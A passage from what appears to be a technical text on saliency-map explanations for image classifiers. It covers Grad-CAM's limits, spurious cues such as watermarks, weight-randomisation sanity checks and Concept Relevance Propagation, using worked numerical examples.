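A real map is finer than this, and a sharper one might trace the thin strokes of letters. Selvaraju and colleagues' sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In their example, it brings out the stripes of a tiger cat. But they also report that Guided Backpropagation maps look nearly identical across classes. The strokes could therefore appear in the combined map for model P as well, because Grad-CAM supplies the region and the fine detail hardly depends on the class.

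### Units that cancel

Give model P a third unit with a weight of −1, one that counts as evidence against "safe". Perhaps it responds to refrigerator handles, and the handle in the top left corner looks like one:

$$A^{\text{handle}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 1 - 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner is now blank, although two units are active there and both affect the class score. Covering the corner completely would remove both activations and leave the score at 0.5, so the blank is correct in that sense. But the network did find something in the corner, and a different handle that didn't activate the third unit would raise the score to 1.

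With a weight of −2 instead of −1, the class score drops to 0 and the top left value before the ReLU is −0.5. The ReLU sets that value to zero, so the map is the same as before even though the score has changed. A gradient map can also lose opposing contributions, because Simonyan and colleagues add the units' products together before taking the absolute value.

### Cues that a reader doesn't recognise

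In the examples so far, the map lacks the necessary information. Sometimes a map does mark a cue in its own region, but the reader can't tell what the cue is. The blue padding that helped a neural network recognise aeroplanes is a likely case. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the padding repeated the pixels at the edge of the photograph, so above an aeroplane it would usually have looked like more sky. Someone who saw that area highlighted could reasonably have concluded that the network used the sky, which would be much less surprising. These researchers were examining their own network, and user studies would have to test how ordinary users fare with planted cues.

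Other cues have no location. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. The networks separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures altered in the same way, but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class, so they had evidently learned to rely on brightness. Because brightness is a property of the whole picture, a saliency map could not single it out by highlighting a region.

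### Colour where the network cannot see

A map can also highlight regions that have no influence on the output. In Grad-CAM this happens because each activation map gets a single weight. A single weight works in the example above, where the network averages each map and so treats every position alike, but a fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position. Suppose one unit has a value of 2 in all four positions, and the next layer gives the top row a weight of 1 and the bottom row a weight of 0. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.5 and multiplies each activation by it, so the map has a value of 1 everywhere, including the bottom row, which has no effect on the output.

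Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this on a realistic network. They set to zero the VGG-16 weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last activation maps to the next layer, and kept them at zero throughout training. Filters near the cut still pick up some of the image below it, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows of the image, 24 per cent of its area, had no effect on the network's output. The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent without this change.

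They then made pictures containing two objects of the same class, with one of them in the hidden strip, and measured

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map would have $\mu = 0$. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on one set of pictures and 0.22 on the other. Five related methods scored between 0.19 and 0.33, and a sixth, EigenCAM, scored above 0.5 on both sets. These ratios are not shares of the map. A map with the same value everywhere would have $\mu = 0.49$, so Grad-CAM did put less weight on the hidden strip than an uninformative map would, but it should have put none there.

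Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the effect should be expected in a simpler network with one fully connected layer and more than 20 filters. On average, Grad-CAM gives a positive value wherever the image contains any activity, even if the network doesn't use that region. The proof covers only networks with random starting weights, so the evidence for trained networks comes from the experiment.

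One method, HiResCAM, had a $\mu$ of exactly zero. It multiplies each position in an activation map by that position's own gradient instead of averaging the gradients first. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations the network used whenever the network ends in a single fully connected layer. This corrects the locations, but HiResCAM still adds the units together, so models P and Q also have the same HiResCAM map.

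### The horse photographs

The source tag on the PASCAL VOC horses is the best-known case in which a saliency map did expose an unintended cue. The Fisher vector model that used the tag has no hidden units of the kind discussed here, but LRP adds up its components' contributions in much the same way.

The test results gave little reason for suspicion. Over all 20 classes, the Fisher vector model was clearly worse than the neural network, with an average precision of 60.0 per cent against 72.1. On horses it almost matched the network, at 80.5 against 81.6. That was odd in hindsight, but the cause can't be found from benchmark scores alone.

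When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out, the positive scores in that corner of the LRP map vanished, and the rest of the map did not change. The model computes one summary of the whole image and seven more for separate parts of it, such as the four quarters. It can therefore easily learn to give special weight to whatever appears in one corner, which is probably part of why it relies on the tag.

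The same approach showed that the model recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. The model labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". The Fisher vector model and the neural network both recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, which suggested that both used the hurdles as a cue. The Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the hurdles, but the neural network's maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network was responding to horses photographed head-on in mid-jump. No edits to the pictures support that conclusion, so it is less secure than the finding about the tag.

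Like the tag, the water and the hurdles lay outside the object, so their location was enough to identify them.

Clark and colleagues dispute even this success. They ask whether a map would have marked the tag if the model had not used it. To find out, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks.

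The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures in which the watermark no longer indicated a dog, while networks trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on every test set. Clark and colleagues then applied five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of LRP, to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was typically around 2 with a watermark and around 1 without one, regardless of how the networks had been trained. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had learned from watermarks that indicated the class or from balanced ones accounted for 2 to 3 per cent.

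The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. But their AUROC was somewhat lower on pictures with watermarks, so the watermarks may really have disturbed their scores. The balanced networks are stronger evidence, because watermarks barely affected their accuracy, yet the maps highlighted the watermarks about as much as for the networks with the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also reversed the encoding of the pictures, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed as well as before, but three of the five methods generally gave the bright watermark less importance instead of more. The formulas help explain this, because Integrated Gradients can't give much importance to pixels whose values are close to its baseline, which is often zero.

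The study used one type of convolutional network, ran every method with its default settings, and didn't include Grad-CAM. It also discarded the sign of the scores, which might have distinguished some of the networks. Even so, the study changes how one should read the horse case. A saliency map that highlights a tag is a reason to suspect the model, but the proof came from cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car, a test that doesn't depend on any map.

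### Sorting maps into groups

Nobody can inspect thousands of maps by eye, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a small grid of the same size, in their case 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside. The method computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the pattern of links. If the maps fall into four completely separate groups, four of these numbers are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so one looks for several values close to zero followed by a jump.
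5. Show a person examples from each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups in the Fisher vector model's horse maps. One contained horses with riders, and another contained hurdles and other riding equipment. The remaining two contained the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The photographs alone formed only one group, so the sorting depended on the model.

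The tag ended up in two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, argue that a watermark that moved from picture to picture would probably be scattered over many groups, and people might not recognise it as a single cue. SpRAy also shrinks the maps, which supports their point. Lapuschkin and colleagues obtained similar results with 5 by 5 grids, where each cell covers a 25th of the picture, too coarse to show the shape of the letters as well as their position. For safes with a watermark across the door, SpRAy might produce a group of maps centred on the door, which would give the person inspecting it no reason to suspect a problem.

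### Naming the regions

Hinns and Martens propose a method that doesn't depend on position. A Segment Attribution Table lists the named parts of an image, such as "eyes" or "watermark", together with the average saliency of each:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} M_i(x,y)\,A(x,y)$$

$A$ is the saliency map, $M_i$ is 1 inside part $i$ and 0 outside it, and $Z_i$ is the number of pixels in the part. The part names and outlines come from DINO-X, a separate segmentation model that finds whatever parts the user asks for. Averaging the scores over many images then shows which parts tend to score highest, wherever they appear.

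To test the tables with a planted cue, the researchers put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs in a set of horses and zebras. They trained a separate network for each of several proportions of watermarked zebras. The watermark began to stand out in the tables when about 15 per cent of the zebras had one, but test accuracy remained fairly stable until the proportion passed 25 per cent. At the extreme, a network classified every picture with a watermark as a zebra and every picture without one as a horse.

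This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Clark and colleagues. Hinns and Martens used the same watermarked test pictures for every network, so differences between the tables must have come from the networks. If the maps depended only on how conspicuous a watermark is, the watermark would have ranked equally high for every network. The two experiments used different watermarks and different measures, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

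The tables score only the parts that someone has named in advance. For the zebra experiment, Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for regions typical of the class and edited its suggestions into a list of 12 parts. They then replaced "neck" with "watermark". Someone who didn't already suspect watermarks would have had no row for them. The average can also hide opposing scores, because Hinns and Martens take the absolute value only after averaging, so positive and negative pixels within a part cancel.

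A more basic limit applies to SpRAy as well, because both methods take saliency maps as their input. If two models have the same map for every picture, they also have the same groups and the same tables. Sorting or naming the Grad-CAM maps of models P and Q therefore cannot distinguish the models, because the maps do not show how they differ.

### Editing the image

Removing the lettering distinguishes the models in the example because only model Q's score drops. This test measures the class score directly and doesn't need a saliency map, although a map can suggest where to edit.

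An earlier method by Hinns and Martens, Counterfactual Frequency tables, applies this to whole datasets. It edits named parts of each image and counts how often each name occurs among the edits that change the predicted label. Hinns and Martens acknowledge that some images contribute nothing because no edit changes their label, that classifying every edited copy takes time, and that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly on large modern networks.

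For a watermark on a safe, the edit also has to remove the letters while leaving a convincing door. Covering the whole region with a grey box would deactivate both the door unit and the lettering unit. The scores of models P and Q would both fall to zero, so the experimenter would learn no more than the map already showed. Even a perfect edit shows only that the score depends on the lettering, not which units are responsible. If model Q had two lettering units with a weight of 0.5 each, removing the letters would lower its score by the same amount.

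## Saliency maps that barely change when the weights are randomised

Training changes a network only through its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map can't contain any information about what the hidden units learned to detect. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two randomisation tests on this idea and applied them to the most widely used methods of the time.

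Saliency methods differed in how much their maps depended on the weights. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the tests and that plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. For other methods, including Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps.

### Randomising the weights

The main experiment used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues computed a saliency map for a photograph, gave the output layer new random weights, and computed the map again. They repeated this block by block towards the input until, after 17 steps, nothing the network had learned was left. They call this procedure cascading randomisation. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to see which layers a map depends on. They also tested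 two small networks, one convolutional and one with only fully connected layers, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes).

They used four measures to compare the maps before and after. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score. One version keeps the signs of the scores and the other uses absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical maps. The last measure divides each map into cells, records the edge directions in each cell as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), and correlates the two maps' histograms. The researchers also compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero, so a high value means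 that two maps resemble each other.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change on any network or dataset tested, however many layers had random weights. They also stayed almost the same when only one layer was randomised, no matter which. Adebayo and colleagues also applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and could not tell its map from that of a network with completely random weights.

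The plain gradient map changed substantially. So did the SmoothGrad map, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the SmoothGrad map came to resemble a noisy edge drawing rather than pure noise. Grad-CAM also passed, according to Adebayo and colleagues, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were clustered at the top with those of Guided Backpropagation, which failed. SSIM alone would not have separated the two methods.

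Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomised. These maps also resembled the originals when measured by SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, so the maps no longer showed which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it.

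Integrated Gradients therefore passes or fails depending on whether the user looks at the signs. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 note in which Sundararajan and Taly showed that the method passes cascading randomisation when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements agree. However, someone who sees only the absolute values, perhaps as a colour overlay, could mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

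### Training on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of these labels. Since the labels were unrelated to the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for a network trained on shuffled labels as for one trained on the correct labels can't explain how images relate to their labels or, in Adebayo and colleagues' example, how CT scans relate to their diagnoses.

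The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more separate patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps again kept the shape of the digit, though many of the signs changed. Chaszczewicz notes that for most methods, the maps of a handwritten zero look very similar whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled labels.

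The random-label test on MNIST is weaker evidence than it looks, because the digit is the only thing in each picture. A network that has memorised random labels must still tell the pictures apart, so a map that highlights the digit may be right both for that network and for one trained on the true labels. The signs and the finer distribution of scores should differ, but a person looking at the maps could easily miss that.

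### Why a random network can produce a convincing map

Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only in what it does at each ReLU. Let $z$ be the unit's activation, $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above, and $R'$ the signal that goes on to the layer below. Then

$$R' = \mathbf{1}[z>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R>0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary back-propagation has only the condition on $z$. The condition on $R$ removes every negative signal.

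Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that this method partly reconstructs the input image, in a way unrelated to the network's decision. According to their theory, this happens because the method removes negative signals and because each unit in a convolutional network responds only to a small neighbourhood, neither of which depends on what the network has learned.

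Adebayo and colleagues looked for a more general reason in a very small network. It has one convolutional layer with a single filter of 3 by 3 weights, followed by a ReLU, and its output is the sum of the whole activation map. Away from the borders, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights, indexed from its centre, and $a$ is 1 wherever the ReLU lets a value through and 0 where it doesn't. The brightness of the pixels affects the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some may be on and others off, so the gradient changes there.

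A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the brightness is 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and the filter multiplies each pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself and its right neighbour by −3, 1 and 1. With the filter's weights replaced by 2, −1 and 0.5, the gradients are completely different, but they still stand out at the edge:

| Pixel brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
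|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, weights −3, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, weights 2, −1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

*A constructed example. The row continues with the same brightness on both sides.*

A filter whose weights are all positive doesn't do this, because every ReLU is on and the gradient is flat. The example also can't be the whole explanation, because it applies to the plain gradient, which did change in Inception v3. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for networks with many layers.

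Methods that multiply the gradient by the input give zero wherever a pixel's value is zero, whatever the weights are, so their maps of a white digit on a black background are always blank outside the digit. If the gradient at each pixel were randomly 1 or −1, the absolute values of the map would exactly copy the image, while the signs would be noise. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result, especially for images with large blank areas. This fits their measurements for Integrated Gradients, where the absolute values stayed similar when the weights were randomised but the signs did not.

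Their algebra for Integrated Gradients contains a slip. For a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with baseline $\bar{x}$, the paper gives the scores as $(x-\bar{x}) \odot w/2$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. But the gradient of a linear function is $w$ at every point on the path, so its average is also $w$, and the correct result is

$$(x-\bar{x}) \odot w$$

These scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, as completeness requires, whereas the paper's version adds up to half of that. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because a constant factor doesn't change the pattern of the map.

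#### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for the same photographs and found some of the maps strikingly similar to it. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods least sensitive to the weights. An object's edges can coincide with what a person considers relevant, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that the viewer may then take a drawing of those edges as an explanation of the prediction.

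However, a map can look like an edge drawing and still depend on the weights. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that looks for pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. Its maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, so the study compared them before and after randomising all the weights, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation was 0.278. The strongly highlighted areas barely overlapped, with an intersection over union of 0.042.

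### Tasks in which the maps ought to differ

ImageNet photographs usually show one main object near the centre. A random network's map might highlight that object because it stands out from the background, and a trained network's map might highlight it because it determines the label. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the two maps may therefore be similar because of the task and not the saliency method. The task is a confounder because it influences both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps.

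They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In another task, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of whichever picture belonged to a chosen group of five classes. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs until its accuracy was about 77 per cent.

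Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed in both tasks. For the espresso and baboon pair, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both pictures. Guided Backpropagation must therefore depend at least partly on the weights. The result also held for an ordinary MNIST digit when Yona and Greenfeld trained the network to detect whether the bottom half of the picture was missing.

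This is a good reason not to attribute the original result to the method alone. Binder and colleagues cite another study by Kokhlikyan and colleagues in which the same methods performed very differently on different networks and tasks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the tests to networks that locate and classify objects, and reports that the explanations for one of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

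The redesigned tasks don't show that Guided Backpropagation is useful on ordinary photographs, though. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and tested only two methods. In their pairs, the relevant and irrelevant objects are in different places, so a method can pass just by highlighting a different location. In the photograph of the safe, the lettering lies across the door, so both possible cues are in the same place. That photograph is more like the original ImageNet experiment, where Guided Backpropagation failed, than an image of an espresso beside a baboon. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they tested pass once the task is suitable.

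### Noise and intact layers

Binder and colleagues make a different criticism, that a map can do well in the test because it is bad. The pattern part of SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in a window of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If a map is random noise, the expected covariance is zero and SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from this. Binder and colleagues conclude that the scores can support a yes-or-no answer about whether randomisation has an effect, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

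They also argue that randomising from the top leaves too much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Large activations in the lower layers also tend to dominate the layers above, whatever random weights those layers have. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, and the first group makes a positive contribution to a unit above, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the second group only about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

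Shortcut connections have a similar effect. Randomising one layer near the top of ResNet34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because a shortcut carried most of the information around that layer. The LRP map hardly changed, which was correct, since the network's output hadn't changed much either.

These are sound objections to reading much into the early steps of cascading randomisation, but they don't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps looked the same at the last step. Every layer had random weights by then, so the original and randomised networks shared only their architecture and the input image.

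Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with a more direct one. For the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest saliency, one after another, and recorded how the network's output fell. If a map has found the regions that matter, the output should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, roughly the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test.

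However, this may not show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights. Blurring the edges of the main object should hurt almost any image classifier, so a map that follows edges could do well without containing any information about the particular network. Including an edge detector would have tested this, but the comparison did not have one.

#### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. To reduce the advantage of noisy maps, they averaged each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomised networks. They also randomised the layers starting from the input. Averaging made the two networks' gradient-based maps much more alike but made little difference to those from Guided Backpropagation and one form of LRP, so the original test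 had favoured the gradient-based methods.

The correction was small compared with the differences between methods. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34, and on ResNet18 from about 0.50 to 0.46. Averaging over more than 50 copies made little further difference. By this measure, the noise that averaging removes accounted for only about a tenth of the gap.

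The other revision avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The test score is

$$q = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the map from each network. They expect a faithful method to give a more complex map once the network is random, so $q$ should be positive. They tried ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and none was consistently best. None reached the entropy of a completely random map either.

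This revised test calculates entropy from a histogram, which doesn't record where the scores are, so shuffling all the pixels of a map would leave its entropy unchanged. A map that moved from the espresso to the baboon could have a $q$ of zero, the same as one that didn't change at all. The test can show that a random network produces a more complex map, but a low $q$ is not evidence that the map doesn't depend on the weights.

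### Chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the weight test on two Inception v3 networks, one that detected pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and one that detected pneumonia. Guided Backpropagation passed on both. Arun and colleagues randomised all the layers and measured the SSIM between the old and new maps for the same image. A method passed if this was lower than the average SSIM between the trained network's maps for 50 random pairs of images, which meant that randomising the weights changed the map more than switching to another patient's X-ray did on average.

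| Method | Pneumothorax: after randomisation | Pneumothorax: threshold | Pneumonia: after randomisation | Pneumonia: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

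*Average SSIM for five of the eight methods tested by Arun and colleagues. A method passes if its value after randomisation is below its threshold.*

The plain gradient maps changed more than Guided Backpropagation's in both experiments, which is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' ranking. The gradient failed for pneumothorax only because each method has its own threshold, and the gradient's was lower. Guided Backpropagation passed for pneumothorax by 0.004, when the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.08. Its score stayed above the threshold until the last layer to be randomised, the one nearest the image, had random weights.

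The threshold is sensible, but it makes the test easier for a method whose maps look alike for every patient. Chest X-rays all show ribs and lungs in similar positions, so maps that trace those shapes would resemble each other, which would raise the threshold. The result is some evidence that Guided Backpropagation depends on the weights, and it contradicts the claim that the method's maps never change, but it doesn't show that the change reflects anything the network learned about disease.

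### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Researchers still use the weight test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model. Some researchers have become more cautious. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check and cites Binder and colleagues' objections. The paper randomises only three layers at the top of VGG-16, so the objection about intact lower layers applies to its results.

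*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that two measures can give very different results for the same pair of saliency maps. It tests a vision transformer designed to produce its own map, with one score per image patch. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the highest-scoring tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what one would expect by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and fairly even. For example, if two patches score 1.0 and 1.2 in one map and 1.2 and 1.0 in the other, the cosine is 0.98 even though the order is reversed.

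In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the disagreement has a different cause. LIME and KernelSHAP divide an image into patches of neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and give every pixel in a patch the same score. After randomisation, their maps had a low rank correlation with the originals on VGG-16 and a vision transformer, but a HOG similarity of about 0.86. The patch outlines come from the image, so they appear in the map whatever the scores are. A person might well see the same outlines and conclude that the explanation hadn't changed.

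Comparing each map with the input image can help to separate these effects. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks, does this for Integrated Gradients. It measures how similar the trained and randomised networks' maps are to each other and to the input, using five sets of random weights. If both maps resemble the input as much as they resemble each other, the input is a likely source of the similarity. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with an edge detector's output for a similar purpose, but relied more on visual impressions.

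### What a pass leaves open

If a method's maps don't depend on the weights, they are useless for finding unintended units. Suppose a Guided Backpropagation map of the watermarked safe shows sharp letters. If the network gives the same map with random weights, the letters aren't evidence that training produced a lettering unit, let alone that the classifier uses one. The calculation is worth repeating with random weights on the same network and photograph before drawing any conclusion, because the result can differ between tasks.

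A pass is much weaker evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. In an extreme example, Binder and colleagues prove that a map of pure noise gets one of the best possible scores. Grad-CAM is a more realistic example. Randomising all the layers scrambles the activation maps and so changes the Grad-CAM map. But models P and Q have identical Grad-CAM maps, even though one relies on the door and the other on the lettering.

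The weight test can't detect this failure because it replaces all the learned weights in a layer at once and compares a trained network with a damaged one. Someone investigating the safe needs to distinguish two trained networks that both work well but use different cues. Clark and colleagues compared such networks with their watermarked cats and dogs, and the maps barely distinguished them.

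## Attributing a prediction to individual units

Models P and Q have the same class score for "safe" and the same Grad-CAM map, but model P's score comes from its door unit and model Q's from its lettering unit. A score for each unit would distinguish the two models. LRP already computes one for every hidden unit before it reaches the pixels, but most people who use it keep only the final map. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method that Achtibat and colleagues applied to the faces of different ages, keeps these scores and traces each one separately to the pixels it came from.

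### One map for each unit

LRP starts with the chosen class's score and passes it down layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to their contributions to it. The shares in each layer therefore add up to the class score, if we ignore bias terms.

CRP adds a mask. At a layer of the user's choice, it sets the shares of all units to zero except for a chosen set $\theta$:

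$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\mathbf{1}[j \in \theta]\,R_j$$

$R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the part of unit $j$'s share that goes to unit $i$ in the layer below, and $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$. Without the mask, this is the basic LRP rule.

The full procedure for one image is as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and save all the activations.
2. Choose a class and pass its score down to the layer of interest with the LRP rule.
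3. Add up each channel's shares over all positions in its activation map. This gives one total per channel, and the user ranks the channels by their totals.
4. Pick a channel near the top, set the shares of all other channels in the layer to zero, and continue down to the pixels. This gives a map for that channel alone.
5. Look at the channel's reference images to decide what it responds to.

A small network shows how the maps fit together. Suppose an image has three pixels, each with a value of 1. A door unit has weights of 2, 2 and 0 for these pixels, so its activation is 4. A lettering unit with weights of 0, 2 and 2 also has an activation of 4, and a refrigerator-handle unit with weights of 2, 0 and 0 has an activation of 2. The class score for "safe" is the sum of these activations multiplied by 1, 0.5 and −1, so the units contribute 4, 2 and −2, for a score of 4. To make the lettering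 map, CRP sets the 4 and the −2 to zero and passes down only the 2. The second and third pixels each supplied half of the lettering unit's input, so each gets 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door unit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Lettering unit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Handle unit | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary LRP map | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

*A constructed example. Each column adds up to the value in the ordinary map.*

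Pixel 1 is blank in the ordinary map even though two units use it. The door and lettering units each contribute half of the total at pixels 2 and 3, but the bottom row shows only the sums.

The totals can also show that a unit contributed more than the brightness of an ordinary map suggests. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, VGG-16 recognises a dog, and the ordinary map is most intense around its eye. The fur unit has a larger total than the eye unit, but it is spread over many more pixels. With invented numbers, a total of 30 spread over 600 pixels of fur is 0.05 per pixel, while a total of 10 spread over 20 pixels of eye is 0.5 per pixel.

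Negative totals are informative too. Achtibat and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female. For one picture that it correctly labelled "female", the ordinary map had negative scores on the person's bright yellow collar. The reference images for the channels behind those scores showed shirt collars in general, so the network had apparently learned to associate a type of clothing with men. From the map alone, a reader might have concluded that the network counted the colour against "female".

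### Reference images that show how a unit is used

A total shows how much a unit contributed, but someone still has to find out what the unit responds to. The images that activate it most are the usual guide. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximisation, or RelMax, which instead picks the images in which the unit contributed most to the class score. The two methods rank images by

$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x)$$

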